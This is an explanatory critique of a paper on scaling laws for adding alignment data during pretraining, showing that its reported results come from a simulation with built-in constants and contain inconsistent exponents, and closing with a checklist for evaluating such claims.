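*Scaling Laws for Alignment Pretraining*, an anonymous paper on adding alignment data during pretraining, appears to answer the question directly. It reports that the best model size grows as C^0.476 and the best amount of alignment data as C^0.524, close to the Chinchilla result. The experiments supposedly cover eight model sizes from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and the fitted law explains 99.996% of the variation.

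No one trained these models. The set-up section describes a "deterministic simulation with controlled noise", and the limitations paragraph says that the data come from a formula chosen in advance. A table lists the "true" constants next to the fitted ones. The fitted exponent for data is close, at 0.342 against 0.340, but the fitted coefficient for model size is 42% too low. The close fit shows that the program can roughly recover a formula from data generated by that formula, which is not evidence about how language models behave.

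The paper reports that the best model size grows as C^0.476, which is inconsistent with both its built-in and fitted exponents. The built-in exponents, 0.352 for model size and 0.340 for data, imply C^0.491, and the fitted exponents imply C^0.512. The paper does not explain the difference. It also presents a negative interaction between alignment data and later training as confirmation that the two work well together, although that value was another input to the simulation.

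Simulated data are useful for testing whether a method works. Czech and colleagues used them properly, to see whether parabolas recover an answer they already knew. A reader can usually tell whether results came from real training runs by looking for the training text, hardware, learning rates and released models. Almost perfect agreement with a smooth law is another reason to check, since real training runs vary with their random starting points.

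### A checklist for a claimed shift

1. Did the researchers train and test real models, and can others inspect the runs?
2. Did they compare models with equal pretraining compute, on both sides of the lowest point, at several budgets?
3. Did every model finish its own learning-rate schedule and learn without a larger teacher?
4. Did they choose the safety settings by the same procedure at every size, with the best learning rate inside the range tested?
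5. Did every model meet the same safety target, and does the analysis include those that failed?
6. Did they separate refusals from wrong answers and check the test for contamination?
7. Is the shift larger than the variation between repeated runs, and does it appear with both a parabola and a fit of the whole formula?
8. Does it survive when they leave out the smallest size, and do the slopes stay steady towards the top of the range?
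9. Does a control group with the same amount of further training, but no refusals, show a smaller shift or none?
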